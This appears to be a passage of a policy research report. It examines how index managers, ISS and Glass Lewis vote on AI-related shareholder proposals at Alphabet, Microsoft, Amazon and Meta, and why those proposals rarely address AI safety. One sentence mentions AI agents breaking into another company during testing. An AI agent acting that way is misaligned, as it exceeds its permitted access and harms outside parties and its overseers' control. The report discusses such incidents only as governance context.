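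BlackRock used to support far more environmental and social proposals. It backed over 40% of them in 2020–21 and 8.7% in 2023, according to *BlackRock, Vanguard, and State Street turned against environmental and social proposals* (Gordon and Murray, 2023). Support fell to about 4% in 2024, by The Daily Signal's count (2025). In the 2025 season BlackRock backed 7 of 358, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *BlackRock Releases Annual Voting Report* (2025). In the year to June 2026 it backed 1 of 318. Those 318 appear to include 61 proposals asking companies to do less about social or environmental risks, but excluding them barely changes the support rate.

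Other investors also became less supportive of such proposals. BlackRock reports that median support for them at US companies fell from 13.0% to 6.7% in two years, although part of that fall must come from the Big Three themselves, because they cast so many votes. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

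These totals nearly settle how the two largest managers voted on AI proposals after Stewart and Meng's study ended. Vanguard supported none of the 241 environmental and social proposals it voted on at US companies in 2025. BlackRock cast only one vote in favour in the year to June 2026, so it supported at most one AI proposal in that period, apart from any it classed as governance.

The managers do use their voting power on governance. BlackRock supported 87 of 664 governance proposals that year, mostly ones that strengthened the rights of minority shareholders. At Alphabet, a proposal to give every share one vote won an estimated 96% of the outside vote. Vanguard and BlackRock each cast more than 10% of that vote, so both must have voted largely in favour. The managers will therefore oppose founders over who controls a company, but so far they have not opposed them over what it does with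 AI.

BlackRock supported one of 318 proposals, which casts doubt on Gordon's hope that index managers would leave the research to specialist campaigners and support their better ideas. Perhaps nearly all the other proposals were bad, but this record gives a campaigner with a good proposal on AI safety little reason to expect the Big Three's votes.

### Investors that have asked for more

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's $2.3 trillion oil fund, and the British manager Legal & General have both published what they expect of companies on AI. Majority Action's summary of the two documents includes several demands that come close to safety decisions: companies should assess risks to society as well as to the business, bring in outside auditors, take extra precautions with high-risk systems, and be able to explain how they trained and tested their systems. A developer that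 took these demands seriously would let outsiders test its models, perhaps before release. Legal & General is itself a large index manager, so a manager can set such expectations while holding the whole market.

Norges and Legal & General are fairly selective when they vote. Norges backed between 40% and 60% of the AI proposals in Stewart and Meng's study, among the lowest rates in Europe, and Legal & General ranked slightly above it. Both supported a 2024 request for Apple to report on its use of AI, which won 37.5% of the vote. Norges was then Apple's eighth-largest shareholder and Legal & General its tenth, according to Sustainable Investor's *Apple AI Proposal Galvanises Investors*. But Legal & General voted against the 2024 proposal on Alphabet's audit committee because it thought the existing board structure was adequate, much the same reason BlackRock gave.

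In 2026 Norges Bank Investment Management backed five of ten shareholder proposals at Meta, including one for an assessment of AI and data privacy, and withheld its vote from a director it considered too busy, according to The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann's reappointment*. It opposed a proposal on the improper use of outside data to develop AI because, it said, Meta did not appear to have significant gaps in how it managed or reported the risk. Even an investor with detailed expectations on AI often accepts a company's existing safeguards.

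Norges announces its votes before meetings, which could in principle persuade other investors to vote the same way. In June 2026 it said it would support a proposal on the risks of governments using Google's cloud and AI services. More than 40 investors backed the proposal, and Nolan (2026) reported in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that the announcement gave it momentum. The proposal won 6% of the votes, or about 18% of the outside vote. Norges's announcement did not persuade most of the large US managers.

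Norges's own stakes are too small to make up for that. It held about $50 billion of Microsoft shares in 2025, a little over 1% of the company, according to Skjeseth (2025), in *Norway*. ThePrint reported in 2026 that Norges had 1.22% of the shares and 0.89% of the votes at Palantir, a data-analysis company whose founders keep control through special shares. Norges backed every shareholder proposal there that year.

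American public pension funds have moved more slowly. Majority Action found two whose voting policies address AI, the San Francisco Employees' Retirement System and the Vermont Pension Investment Commission, and neither is among the 25 largest. Both expect boards to explain how they oversee AI, and both may vote against the responsible directors, but only after poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders. San Francisco's fund says it will generally not base its votes on AI oversight unless such harm has occurred. This kind of rule may deter poor oversight a little, but the fund cannot use it to penalise a developer that takes large risks and has so far avoided harm by luck.

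Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers, goes further and will consider voting against a director where weak governance of AI coincides with "egregious social impact", even if the company's own shareholders lost no money. This is closer to the universal owner's reasoning. But Railpen still waits for the harm to happen, and its policy lists discrimination, misinformation, privacy, emissions and job losses, but not the escape or theft of a dangerous model.

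In private talks with companies, too, the investors most willing to act on AI mostly focus on problems other than whether a frontier model is safe to release. In 2025 the California State Teachers' Retirement System met executives of 18 companies about AI's effect on workers in industries such as retail and health care, and Connecticut's pension funds are asking companies about jobs. Federated Hermes concentrates on smaller software companies that put AI into products, partly because their managers are easier to reach. A coalition led by Amundi, Fidelity International and others does press the largest technology companies, but mainly for ethical principles and human rights assessments.

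### Splitting the vote

Two teams separately decide Vanguard's votes in the table at the start of this section. Vanguard divided its stewardship between them on 12 January 2026. The team at Vanguard Capital Management handles voting for Vanguard's global index funds and most of its shares outside the United States. The team at Vanguard Portfolio Management handles voting for US funds that track a sector or a style of company, and for funds that pick shares by computer model. Blarkad's figures suggest that the first team controls roughly two-thirds of Vanguard's votes at Alphabet.

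Despite the split, Vanguard's two teams follow identical voting policies for US companies in 2026, though these may diverge later, according to Westcott's *Vanguard Releases 2026 U.S. Voting Policies*. Vanguard's communication with companies may change sooner. In its *Vanguard 2026 Policy update*, Georgeson, which advises companies on shareholder votes, expects Vanguard to be less inclined to give them direct feedback. If Georgeson is right, AI developers will learn less about what Vanguard wants, and Vanguard will have less private influence on their safety decisions even if its votes stay the same.

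BlackRock has separate teams for its index funds and its actively managed funds, but index funds hold more than 90% of its clients' shares. Its Voting Choice programme is more important. Since 2022 it has let some clients pick a voting policy other than BlackRock's own. In June 2026, clients with $3.96 trillion of the $8.79 trillion in BlackRock's index share portfolios could use the programme. Clients with $923 billion did, or 23% of the eligible money and about 10% of the total. Another $208 billion follows a separate BlackRock policy for funds with climate goals. Vanguard also lets investors in certain index funds choose a policy.

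These programmes take votes away from the manager, but their immediate effect on AI proposals is, if anything, to increase support. BlackRock's standard policy produces almost no votes in favour, so a client who leaves it can hardly reduce support and may add to it. The effect is small because Voting Choice covers only about a tenth of BlackRock's index shares, which at Alphabet comes to roughly one percentage point of the outside vote. If half of those clients chose policies that favoured a proposal, its support would rise by half a point. Even if every eligible client left the standard policy and voted in favour, the gain would be about five points.

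Splitting does more to limit what the managers could achieve if they changed their minds. A campaigner who persuaded BlackRock's stewardship team today would win most of its 11% of the outside vote at once. After a thorough split, the campaigner would have to persuade hundreds of pension funds and other clients, many of which have no staff who follow AI. A developer would also have less reason to listen in private to a manager that no longer controlled the votes. *The Big Three Shift Approach to Stewardship*, a guide for companies, notes that the changes make the three managers' votes harder to predict. That uncertainty could make a board a little more careful before a close director election, but it gives the board no particular reason to test a model for longer.

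## Proxy advisors and their guidelines on AI

Investors other than the Big Three cast about 70% of the outside vote at Alphabet. Many of them have few people to study the ballots and rely on advice from ISS or Glass Lewis. The Justice Department says the two firms control more than 90% of the proxy advice business, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026). If enough clients follow the firms' advice, an AI campaigner might gain more by persuading an ISS analyst than by persuading BlackRock.

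### From guideline to vote

ISS revises its guidelines once a year. It surveys investors and companies, publishes draft changes, takes comments by email and announces the final version in late November, according to its *Benchmark Policy Changes For Comment 2026* (2025).

ISS's survey for its 2026 guidelines asked whether companies should use an international framework for managing AI risks, such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency. Weil's *Looking Ahead to the 2026 Proxy Season* reports that 58% of investors thought this timely, while 84% of the other respondents thought it too early. ISS did not turn the investors' view into a voting rule. According to Gibson Dunn's *ISS and Glass Lewis Issue Proxy Voting Policy Updates for 2026* (2025), the changes ISS announced in November 2025 dealt with pay, unequal voting rights and social and environmental proposals, and included nothing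 specific to AI.

ISS's new guidelines apply to meetings from 1 February each year. If an AI accident in March exposed a new kind of risk, ISS would normally have no written rule about it until the following February, although its analysts could consider the accident under their general rules.

If a shareholder asks Microsoft to report on how its board reviews tests for dangerous AI capabilities, an analyst at a proxy advisor such as Glass Lewis reads the proposal, the board's reply and what Microsoft has published, then recommends a vote for or against. The analyst has many other ballots to review. Glass Lewis' *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* puts the firm's coverage at more than 30,000 meetings a year, for clients who manage over $40 trillion. Clients get the analyst's report weeks before the voting deadline, and Microsoft can send them a rebuttal through Glass Lewis.

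Glass Lewis relies only on public information, so its analysts can check whether Microsoft has a committee responsible for AI, but not whether that committee saw a worrying test result and let the release go ahead.

For clients who use an advisor's benchmark policy, the voting platform fills in the recommended vote. The client's staff can change it until the deadline, but if they do nothing, the platform can submit it automatically, which critics call robo-voting. For clients with their own guidelines, the platform fills in a vote based on those, which may be the opposite of the benchmark recommendation. An advisor's direct power therefore comes mostly from clients who use its benchmark policy and rarely override it.

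### When poor AI oversight can cost a director votes

Glass Lewis has had a rule on AI since 2025, and its list of changes for 2026 doesn't include any to that rule. It expects every company that develops or uses AI to disclose how its board oversees AI. But if a company discloses nothing, Glass Lewis will generally still support its directors unless there has been a material incident. Weil's *Glass Lewis Policies Affecting Directors Summary Chart 2026* (2026) also begins its entry on AI oversight with an AI-related incident.

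If there is evidence that poor oversight or management of AI has materially harmed shareholders, Glass Lewis examines which directors or committee were responsible and how the board responded. It may then recommend voting against those directors. The San Francisco and Vermont pension funds follow much the same rule.

If Alphabet's agents broke into another company during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the rule might not apply, because Alphabet's shareholders might lose very little. An investigation or a large fine could make it apply, but the analyst would be reacting to the fine more than to the danger. The rule also ignores a universal owner's losses on its other holdings.

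ISS has to judge oversight of AI under its general rules on directors. *Concise Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2026) recommends voting for every nominee by default and lists exceptions. The relevant exception covers material failures of governance or risk oversight, and ISS's usual examples include large fines and serious legal judgments. Analysts have more discretion under this exception than under Glass Lewis's AI rule, and in principle they could act on a near miss. But a developer would have trouble predicting what would make its directors lose ISS's support, so the rule gives it little reason to change anything in advance.

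Glass Lewis also generally recommends voting against the chair of the governance committee at companies with unequal voting rights and no reasonable time limit on them. At such a company, an additional objection about AI would be hard to detect in the vote count.

### How the advisors judge AI proposals

Until 2026, ISS generally supported several common kinds of social and environmental proposal, subject to some conditions. It now considers them case by case. According to Gibson Dunn, the subjects affected include climate risk, emissions, diversity, human rights in supply chains and political contributions. AI proposals were never among them and come under ISS's general case-by-case test, so the change did not remove a presumption in their favour. It brought ISS's treatment of the better-established subjects closer to its treatment of AI.

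Depending on the proposal, ISS considers whether the company already provides the information, how broad the request is, how the company compares with its peers, and whether it has recently faced significant lawsuits, violations or fines. A request for a report on the data used to train AI can meet these criteria fairly well, because copyright owners have sued several developers.

A proposal about testing before release is less likely to succeed. The large developers already publish much about their tests, and if all of them test too little, none looks bad next to its peers. A fine or lawsuit is also unlikely before the first serious accident. A proposal could still succeed if one developer clearly fell behind, for example by releasing a model without the safety report that its rivals routinely publish. Comparing developers with their peers is more useful for bringing a laggard up to the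 industry's standard than for raising that standard.

Glass Lewis also judges AI proposals case by case. When a proposal wins significant support, generally more than 30%, Glass Lewis expects the board to talk to shareholders and disclose how it has responded. A board can meet this expectation without doing what the proposal asked. The Microsoft proposal on AI data won 36% in December 2024, but most AI proposals fall well short of 30%.

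### What companies disclose

Both advisors have measured how many companies say their boards oversee AI. *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) reports that ISS reviewed the proxy statements of more than 3,000 US companies and found 245 that disclosed some board-level oversight of AI. These companies, about 8% of those reviewed, were concentrated in information technology and a few other industries.

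The figure is much higher among very large companies. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, by Wenger, describes Glass Lewis's review of the S&P 100, an index of 100 of the largest US companies, for 2025. Of these companies, 54% disclosed board oversight of AI, 45% had an AI policy and 28% had both. If the two were statistically independent, about 24% would have both, so they are only loosely connected.

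Wenger then compares Meta, Citigroup and the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Meta has made its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee responsible for AI development and its risks, and it describes AI risks and copyright lawsuits in its annual report. But it did not say in its proxy statement which directors know about AI or whether its directors receive training in it. Wenger writes that some may find this insufficient, given how heavily Meta uses AI, and that several AI proposals at Meta won high support from unaffiliated shareholders.

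Lockheed Martin got the best marks. It splits AI oversight among three committees, identifies directors with AI expertise and describes its ethics principles. Wenger suggests that Lockheed may have received no shareholder proposals on AI because its disclosures satisfied investors. Another possible reason is that AI campaigners have more obvious targets than a defense contractor.

Glass Lewis looked for a responsible committee, directors with relevant skills, training for directors, an AI policy, a discussion of risks, and AI proposals on the ballot. None of these checks concerns a safety decision. Meta could fix every gap in its disclosures by adding a few paragraphs to its proxy statement, without testing its models any longer. A named committee might still help a little, since its members may ask more questions if they expect investors to blame them for an accident.

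### Whether recommendations move votes

The gap in votes between items that ISS supports and items it opposes could appear even if nobody read ISS's reports. Suppose investors would give 30% support to well-drafted proposals and 10% to poor ones without ISS's advice. If ISS supports the well-drafted proposals and opposes the poor ones, its recommendations will predict the 20-point gap even though they didn't change any votes.

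ISS also adjusts its guidelines to match investors' opinions. It said its 2026 change on social and environmental proposals would better reflect "broad shareholder sentiment". Support for such proposals had by then been falling for years. Glass Lewis likewise says its benchmark policy reflects broad investor opinion. When an advisor closely follows its clients' views, their votes will tend to match its recommendations, which makes it look influential even if it isn't.

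To measure influence, a researcher needs similar companies that received different recommendations for reasons unrelated to their merits. Malenko and Shen found such a case in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016). In 2010 and 2011, ISS looked more closely at executive pay if a company's one-year and three-year shareholder returns were both below the median for its industry group. Companies just below that cutoff were much like those just above it, but ISS was more likely to oppose the pay packages of those below.

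The calculation divides the difference in votes at the cutoff by the difference in how often ISS objected. As an invented example, suppose that falling below the cutoff raises the chance of a negative recommendation by 20 percentage points and lowers average support by 5 points. If the cutoff affects votes only through the recommendation, a negative recommendation must lower support by 5 ÷ 0.2 = 25 points. Malenko and Shen's actual estimate was also 25 points. That is a very large effect for pay packages, which usually win over 90% of the vote, but it is seldom enough to defeat one.

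Other methods give smaller estimates. Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010), in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, studied director elections and tried to control for company facts that investors would care about anyway. They concluded that an ISS recommendation shifts between 6% and 10% of votes. Shu (2024), in *The Proxy Advisory Industry*, found that advisors affect how their clients vote and that clients also affect what advisors recommend. Malenko and Shen's design is the most convincing of these on cause and effect, but it covers only pay votes at companies near one cutoff, at a time when regular pay votes were new to most US companies.

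Their estimate is probably too high for AI proposals. ISS's benchmark policy gives one recommendation per proposal, but Fidelity supported most of the AI proposals that Stewart and Meng studied and Vanguard supported none, so they can't both have been following ISS. In Glass Lewis's surveys, 67% of US investors said they evaluate AI issues case by case, while 29% had no benchmark or voting policy on AI. Investors without a policy seem the most likely to accept an advisor's recommendation unchanged.

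Unequal voting rights reduce the effect further. At Alphabet the outside vote is about 32% of all votes cast, so a 25-point shift among outside shareholders would move the total by 8 points, and a shift of 6 to 10 points would move it by 2 or 3. At Microsoft the same recommendation would have its full effect, and a 25-point shift could pass a proposal that would otherwise win 30% of the vote.

Advisors can also influence companies before a vote. Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2015), in *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms*, found that many companies changed their pay plans before the vote to fit the advisors' policies. Something similar could happen with AI if ISS or Glass Lewis began to oppose directors at developers that, for example, did not let outsiders test their models. But pay rules have this effect because they are specific and apply every year. Glass Lewis's AI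 rule applies only after an accident, so a developer's easiest response is to publish a description of the board's oversight and do nothing more unless an accident happens.

### The case against the advisors

Republican officials argue that ISS and Glass Lewis present political advice as financial advice. The attorney general of Texas, for instance, accused them of issuing recommendations that "advance radical political agendas rather than sound financial principles", as quoted in BCLP's *Proxy Advisors Under Scrutiny*. Critics also object that the two firms dominate the market, and that ISS sells consulting to companies while also selling voting advice to their shareholders. An AI developer could in principle buy consulting from ISS while ISS advises shareholders on whether to vote for the developer's directors.

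The advisors reply that their clients choose the policy and have the final say on the vote. Glass Lewis now describes itself in its guidelines as a service provider to clients with many views, and its benchmark policy as one of its products. That fairly answers the charge that advisors impose an agenda on investors, though it is less convincing when a client never reviews the votes filled in for it. The charge of political bias also fits ISS less well now that it has dropped its general support for many social and environmental proposals. The concern about consulting is harder to dismiss, because a client's right to override a recommendation does not remove the advisor's conflict of interest.

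The federal government and several states have acted on these complaints. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reportedly opened an antitrust investigation of both firms in November 2025. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the FTC, the SEC, the Justice Department and the Labor Department to examine the advisors' practices. According to Morrison Foerster, Florida, Texas, Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia have sued ISS. Missouri sued ISS in November 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Hanaway sues ISS, claims it’s secretly pushing ESG agenda*).

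In August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter in which it told ISS that it had "no current intention" of challenging the firm under antitrust law. ISS had said at the time that it would advise only on voting rights and corporate governance, and would stay out of "corporate operations or business activities". The department now says that ISS's consulting for companies contradicts this. In withdrawing the letter, the department did not accuse ISS of a violation, and it stressed that following an advisor's recommendation does not by itself raise competition concerns.

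The old distinction still matters for AI, because advice on which committee should oversee AI is clearly about governance, while advice that a developer should hold back a model is about its operations. An advisor that urged several competing developers to slow down could also be accused of helping them restrict output together. ISS and Glass Lewis therefore have legal as well as commercial reasons to limit their advice to boards and disclosure.

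The advisors have done better in court against attempts to regulate their advice. According to *Proxy Advisor Regulation* (2024), a federal judge ruled in February 2024 that the SEC had exceeded its powers by classing paid voting advice as "solicitation" of proxies, a classification that would have brought heavier regulation. Some states have passed laws requiring advisors to give a financial justification for any recommendation involving sustainability, and courts have blocked enforcement of some of these laws against ISS and Glass Lewis.

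A judge also blocked a Kansas law that put extra requirements on recommendations against management, as reported in Law360's *Kan. Proxy Adviser Law Blocked For Viewpoint Discrimination*. Laws like this would discourage advisors from supporting AI proposals even if they never mentioned AI. Management opposes nearly all of these proposals, so an advisor would face extra work and legal risk for recommending one, but not for siding with the company.

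In March 2026, SEC examiners began asking ISS for data on its recommendations and its clients' votes, and in July the agency issued a subpoena. On 4 September it asked a federal court to enforce the subpoena, while noting that it had not concluded that anyone broke the law (SEC litigation release, 2026). The SEC wants to know whether ISS's advice is "driven by a particular political or policy aim" at its clients' expense (quoted in Insurance Journal, *SEC Seeks Court Order for ISS Client Data Sought in ESG Probe*, 2026).

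ISS told the court on 18 September that the SEC's subpoena was unconstitutional and would force it to hand over millions of lines of data on how its clients voted, according to ISS STOXX's *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (2026). ISS also warned of the risk of political retaliation. At a hearing in late October, the judge appeared reluctant to block the subpoena, according to Law360's *Judge Seems Unswayed By Fears SEC Seeks 'Enemies List'*.

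US mutual funds have less to lose from this because they already publish their votes, but other clients may be more exposed. A client that relies on ISS's advice to vote for an AI proposal that management opposes would have to consider that a government agency might later examine the vote. In September, the SEC also formally proposed rescinding Rule 14a-8, which could leave advisors with far fewer AI proposals to judge.

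### The end of the standard recommendation

In 2027, Glass Lewis will replace its single benchmark policy with several policies, and clients will choose among them or have one tailored to them. Cooley's *Glass Lewis Releases Benchmark Policy Updates* describes the change as a move from a "House View" to four distinct sets of policies. If Microsoft holds its 2026 annual meeting in December, as it usually does, that will be the last meeting at a large AI developer under the old policy.

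Glass Lewis's chief executive, Bob Mann, says investors want voting guidance that reflects their own strategies and preferences. Letting each client choose a policy, instead of issuing one recommendation, also makes political sense because the firm can say that the client, rather than the firm, took a side on a disputed AI proposal.

Some clients are leaving proxy advisors altogether. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset manager, one of the largest in the world, stopped using them for its US votes and moved to an in-house AI tool that helps its staff analyse company meetings. Smaller investors used to need an advisor because they didn't have enough staff to read thousands of proxy statements. Capable AI models can do that reading at low cost, so others will probably follow. But the tool doesn't solve the analysts' basic problem with AI safety, because a proxy statement contains the same information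 whether a person or a model reads it.

These changes could help AI proposals in some cases. An investor who cares about AI can pick a policy that supports them, and the platform will then fill in those votes by default, even on proposals the benchmark policy might have opposed. But a campaigner can no longer hope to move a large block of votes by persuading Glass Lewis to change one rule. The campaigner would have to persuade the firm to change several policies, some of them presumably chosen by clients who want to support management, or approach the clients one at a time.

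## Shareholder proposals on AI and how the votes went

Shareholders of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft rejected every AI proposal they voted on between 2024 and 2026. The table sorts the main proposals by subject. The December 2025 results come from Microsoft (2025), and most of the others come from Glass Lewis and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*.

| Subject | What the proposals asked for | Votes in favour |
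| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | A report on the risks of using outside data improperly | Microsoft 36% (2024), 13.4% (2025); Alphabet 12.3% (2025), 12.2% (2026); Meta 9.9% (2025), 10.2% (2026) |
| Energy and emissions | A report on meeting climate goals despite AI's demand for electricity | Amazon 20.1% (2025), 18.4% (2026); Alphabet 8.2% (2025), 7.3% (2026); Meta 6.9% (2026) |
| Water | A report on water use in AI development | Alphabet 1.5% (2026) |
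| Oil and gas | A report on AI tools that help customers find and produce oil and gas | Microsoft 8.8% (2025) |
| Human rights and military use | A report on how governments or armies might misuse AI and cloud services | Microsoft 26.3% (2025); Alphabet 6.0% (2026) |
| Misinformation | An outside assessment of what more the company could do about false AI output | Alphabet 9.3% (2026) |
| Political and religious bias | A report on the risks of bias in generative AI | Microsoft 0.7% (2025) |
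| Board oversight | AI added to the audit committee's formal duties | Alphabet 3.7% (2026) |
| Jobs | An AI advisory council focused on workers | Amazon 0.001% (2026) |
| Use of AI in general | A report on how the company uses AI | Apple 37.5% (2024) |

Other proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta dealt with deepfakes, discrimination by generative AI and the effect of AI-driven advertising on human rights. At Microsoft's meeting in December 2024, three of the six shareholder proposals were about AI's risks to the company's business and another was about its military work, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*.

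Of the 2026 AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, the one on Amazon's emissions won the most support. Raimonde (2026), in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, reports that the campaign group As You Sow and three religious or sustainable investors filed the same request for a report at all three companies. As You Sow's Kelly Poole told Raimonde that the companies should also commit to powering their data centres without any new fossil fuels. AI safety campaigners could likewise request a report on how the board reviews dangerous test results, in the hope that the company will rush fewer releases.

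### What nobody has voted on

None of these proposals was about dangerous capabilities, testing before release, the security of model weights or the loss of human control. Shareholders may have filed a proposal on one of these subjects that never reached a vote, since companies can keep some proposals off the ballot. Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals in 2026, and none went to a vote.

The results are therefore weak evidence of how investors would vote on a well-drafted proposal about, for example, the theft of model weights. Such a proposal might get more support than those in the table, because a stolen model could cost shareholders far more than a false answer in a search result. It might also get less, because investors can look up a company's electricity use or its copyright lawsuits but have no similar way to check how well it protects its models.

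The proposal on misinformation came closest to addressing testing. Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian fund manager, asked Alphabet's board to commission an outside assessment of what more the company could do about false information from its AI. It cited a finding by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of information, that Gemini repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time.

Alphabet (2026) argued against the proposal by saying that it already tests its models before and after launch. It said Gemini 3 had gone through the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model so far, and that in 2025 one of its teams had completed more than 350 exercises in which staff try to make models misbehave. It also named three outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. A company could give much the same answer to a proposal on dangerous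 capabilities.

### Putting Alphabet's audit committee in charge of AI

The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian group, filed the 2026 proposal on board oversight on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan. The proposal asked Alphabet's board to rewrite the audit committee's charter to give the committee "formal oversight" of the responsible development and deployment of AI and of AI risks to human rights. The committee would also review how Alphabet carried out its AI policies and discuss important matters with the full board.

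This last duty could have extended to safety decisions, because Alphabet's policies cover how it develops its most advanced models. A committee required to review those policies might have asked whether managers followed the company's testing rules before a release. But the proposal did not mention such tests, and most of its supporting argument was about human rights.

In a letter to other shareholders, SHARE (2026) pointed out that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the audit committee's charter in October 2025. Earlier that year, Google had dropped its promise not to develop AI for certain weapons and surveillance, and SHARE said shareholders could not tell whether the board had known about this. The letter also listed expensive legal settlements, including one for $68 million over claims that Google's voice assistant listened to private conversations. It noted that Microsoft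 and Meta already mention AI in a board committee's charter.

Alphabet's board replied that all its directors oversee AI, with help from three committees, including a risk committee created in October 2025. It said that broadly worded charters let the committees be "nimble and flexible", and pointed to the directors' technical expertise and the company's published reports on AI. SHARE objected that dividing the job among three committees makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. It added that, after the reorganisation, Alphabet did not say which committees dealt with AI until it had to answer the proposal.

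Only 3.7% of votes favoured the proposal, or roughly 12% of the outside vote. Yet in a Glass Lewis survey that SHARE cites, almost half of US investors said a committee charter or similar document should cover AI oversight.

The choice of committee may explain much of this gap. Glass Lewis suggests that investors worry about overloading audit committees, and Alphabet's audit committee met 13 times in 2025. Alphabet had also moved several kinds of risk from that committee to the new one, so the proposal would have partly reversed an eight-month-old reorganisation. Letting the board choose the committee might have won more votes, but it would not have satisfied investors content with the existing structure, as Legal & General was in 2024.

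### The training-data proposal

The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC) is a conservative group that also campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. Its proposal asked Alphabet for a yearly report on the risks that "unethical or improper usage of external data" in AI poses to the company and to "public welfare". The report would also cover what Alphabet does about those risks and how it measures whether those steps work.

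NLPC was worried about personal information, copyrighted works and the confidential business information that users type into AI tools. It cited an Irish inquiry into one of Alphabet's models and a lawsuit over Google's tracking of people who browsed in private mode. It also brought up Google's links with US intelligence agencies, a complaint more often heard from the left.

Alphabet's board replied that the company records where the data for each of its models comes from and how it uses that data. Since 2023, website owners have been able to keep their pages out of Google's AI training. The board also mentioned safety evaluations and work with standards bodies. It did not address NLPC's last request, which was to explain how Alphabet measures whether these steps work.

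The proposal won 12.2% of the vote, the most of any AI proposal at Alphabet in 2026 and about 38% of the outside vote. The wording probably helped, because the proposal asked about a risk that had already led to lawsuits and did not prescribe a remedy. A safety proposal could copy this form almost exactly by asking about the risks of a stolen model, what the company does to prevent theft, and how it checks that its precautions work.

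NLPC also won support from investors who disagree with it on other subjects. *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*, an entry in the database of the responsible-investment network PRI, lists several European fund managers that announced support for NLPC's 2024 proposal at Microsoft. One of them, Anima, said more disclosure would help investors assess how Microsoft managed the risks.

### Microsoft's December meetings

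Microsoft has no founder with extra votes, so its results are a better guide to what investors think. The two most popular shareholder proposals in December 2025 were about human rights. One, on data centres in countries with serious human rights problems, won 27.5% of the vote. The other, which asked Microsoft to assess whether customers such as armies were misusing its AI and cloud services, won 26.3%.

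Fifty-nine shareholders filed the second proposal in July 2025, according to *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, a briefing by its supporters. In September, *The Guardian* reported that Microsoft had restricted the Israeli military's use of some of its technology, after journalists revealed that the military was using it for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Restricting who can use a technology is close to a safety decision, and Microsoft did so after the filing but before the vote. The journalists' findings are a more likely cause than the proposal, because Microsoft's first review had missed the misuse and the company began a second one only after the press reports.

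The proposal was one of the most politically divisive on the ballot and met organised opposition. ADL, a Jewish civil rights group, called it "an anti-Israel campaign masquerading as human-rights oversight" in a press release. It still received over a quarter of the votes.

The oil and gas proposal did much worse, with 8.8% of the vote. Two former Microsoft employees, Holly and Will Alpine, filed it because they thought selling AI to oil companies contradicted Microsoft's climate promises, according to As You Sow's *Microsoft AGM* (2025). A proposal on AI bias against religious or political views won 0.7%, and one on censorship in a Microsoft security programme in Europe won 0.8%.

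Microsoft holds its 2026 meeting on 8 December, and shareholders will vote again on the misuse of its AI and cloud services. The filers now own more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). That is still less than 0.02% of the company, so the result will depend on whether the large managers have changed their minds. They may have more information this time, because Microsoft published a summary of its second review in June. The filers say the summary leaves out the review's methods and specific findings.

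### Proposals withdrawn after a deal

Shareholders sometimes withdraw a proposal because the company has agreed to part of it. These proposals never go to a vote, so the table could leave out some of the campaigners' successes. Companies may also settle the most reasonable requests and let the others go to a vote, which would make investors look less interested in AI than they are.

One such deal, made before the period in the table, touched on AI. In 2022 a Catholic congregation asked Microsoft to report on whether its lobbying matched its stated principles on AI, human rights and racial justice. The congregation withdrew the request when Microsoft promised to disclose more about its political activity, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft Pledges to Improve Lobbying Disclosures in Agreement with Investors* (2022).

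In September 2026 Microsoft reached another settlement, this time with NLPC, and agreed to preserve shareholders' right to submit proposals through 2027, even if the SEC rescinds Rule 14a-8 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). The settlement does not directly address AI, but it should keep Microsoft's ballot open to AI proposals for another year.

There is no clear public example from 2024 to 2026 of a developer changing how it builds or releases AI in return for the withdrawal of a shareholder proposal. Some deals may have gone unannounced. For instance, shareholders withdrew three of the twelve proposals that Amazon tried to exclude in 2025, though they may have received nothing in return. The big technology companies seem less willing to bargain than most companies. Open MIC complained in *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023) that neither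 Amazon nor Alphabet had contacted the filers of any proposal it supported that year.

### Why support is low and has fallen

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Over the same period these proposals became more common, and in 2026 there were at least ten for the first time.

The fall in 2026 came mostly from a change in which proposals were on the ballot. Four proposals in the table have results for both years: training data at Alphabet and Meta, and emissions at Amazon and Alphabet. Their average fell 0.6 points, from 12.6% in 2025 to 12.0% in 2026, while the overall average fell 2.2 points.

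The ten 2026 proposals in the table from these three companies average about 7.6% support, so Glass Lewis probably counted the same proposals or nearly the same ones. Leaving out Amazon's advisory council and Alphabet's water report would raise the average to just over 9%. The advisory council's 0.001% may not reflect the proposal's merits, since even the least popular proposals at Alphabet, which criticised the company from the right, won about 0.2%. A shareholder may have presented the Amazon proposal at the meeting itself, after nearly everyone had voted by proxy.

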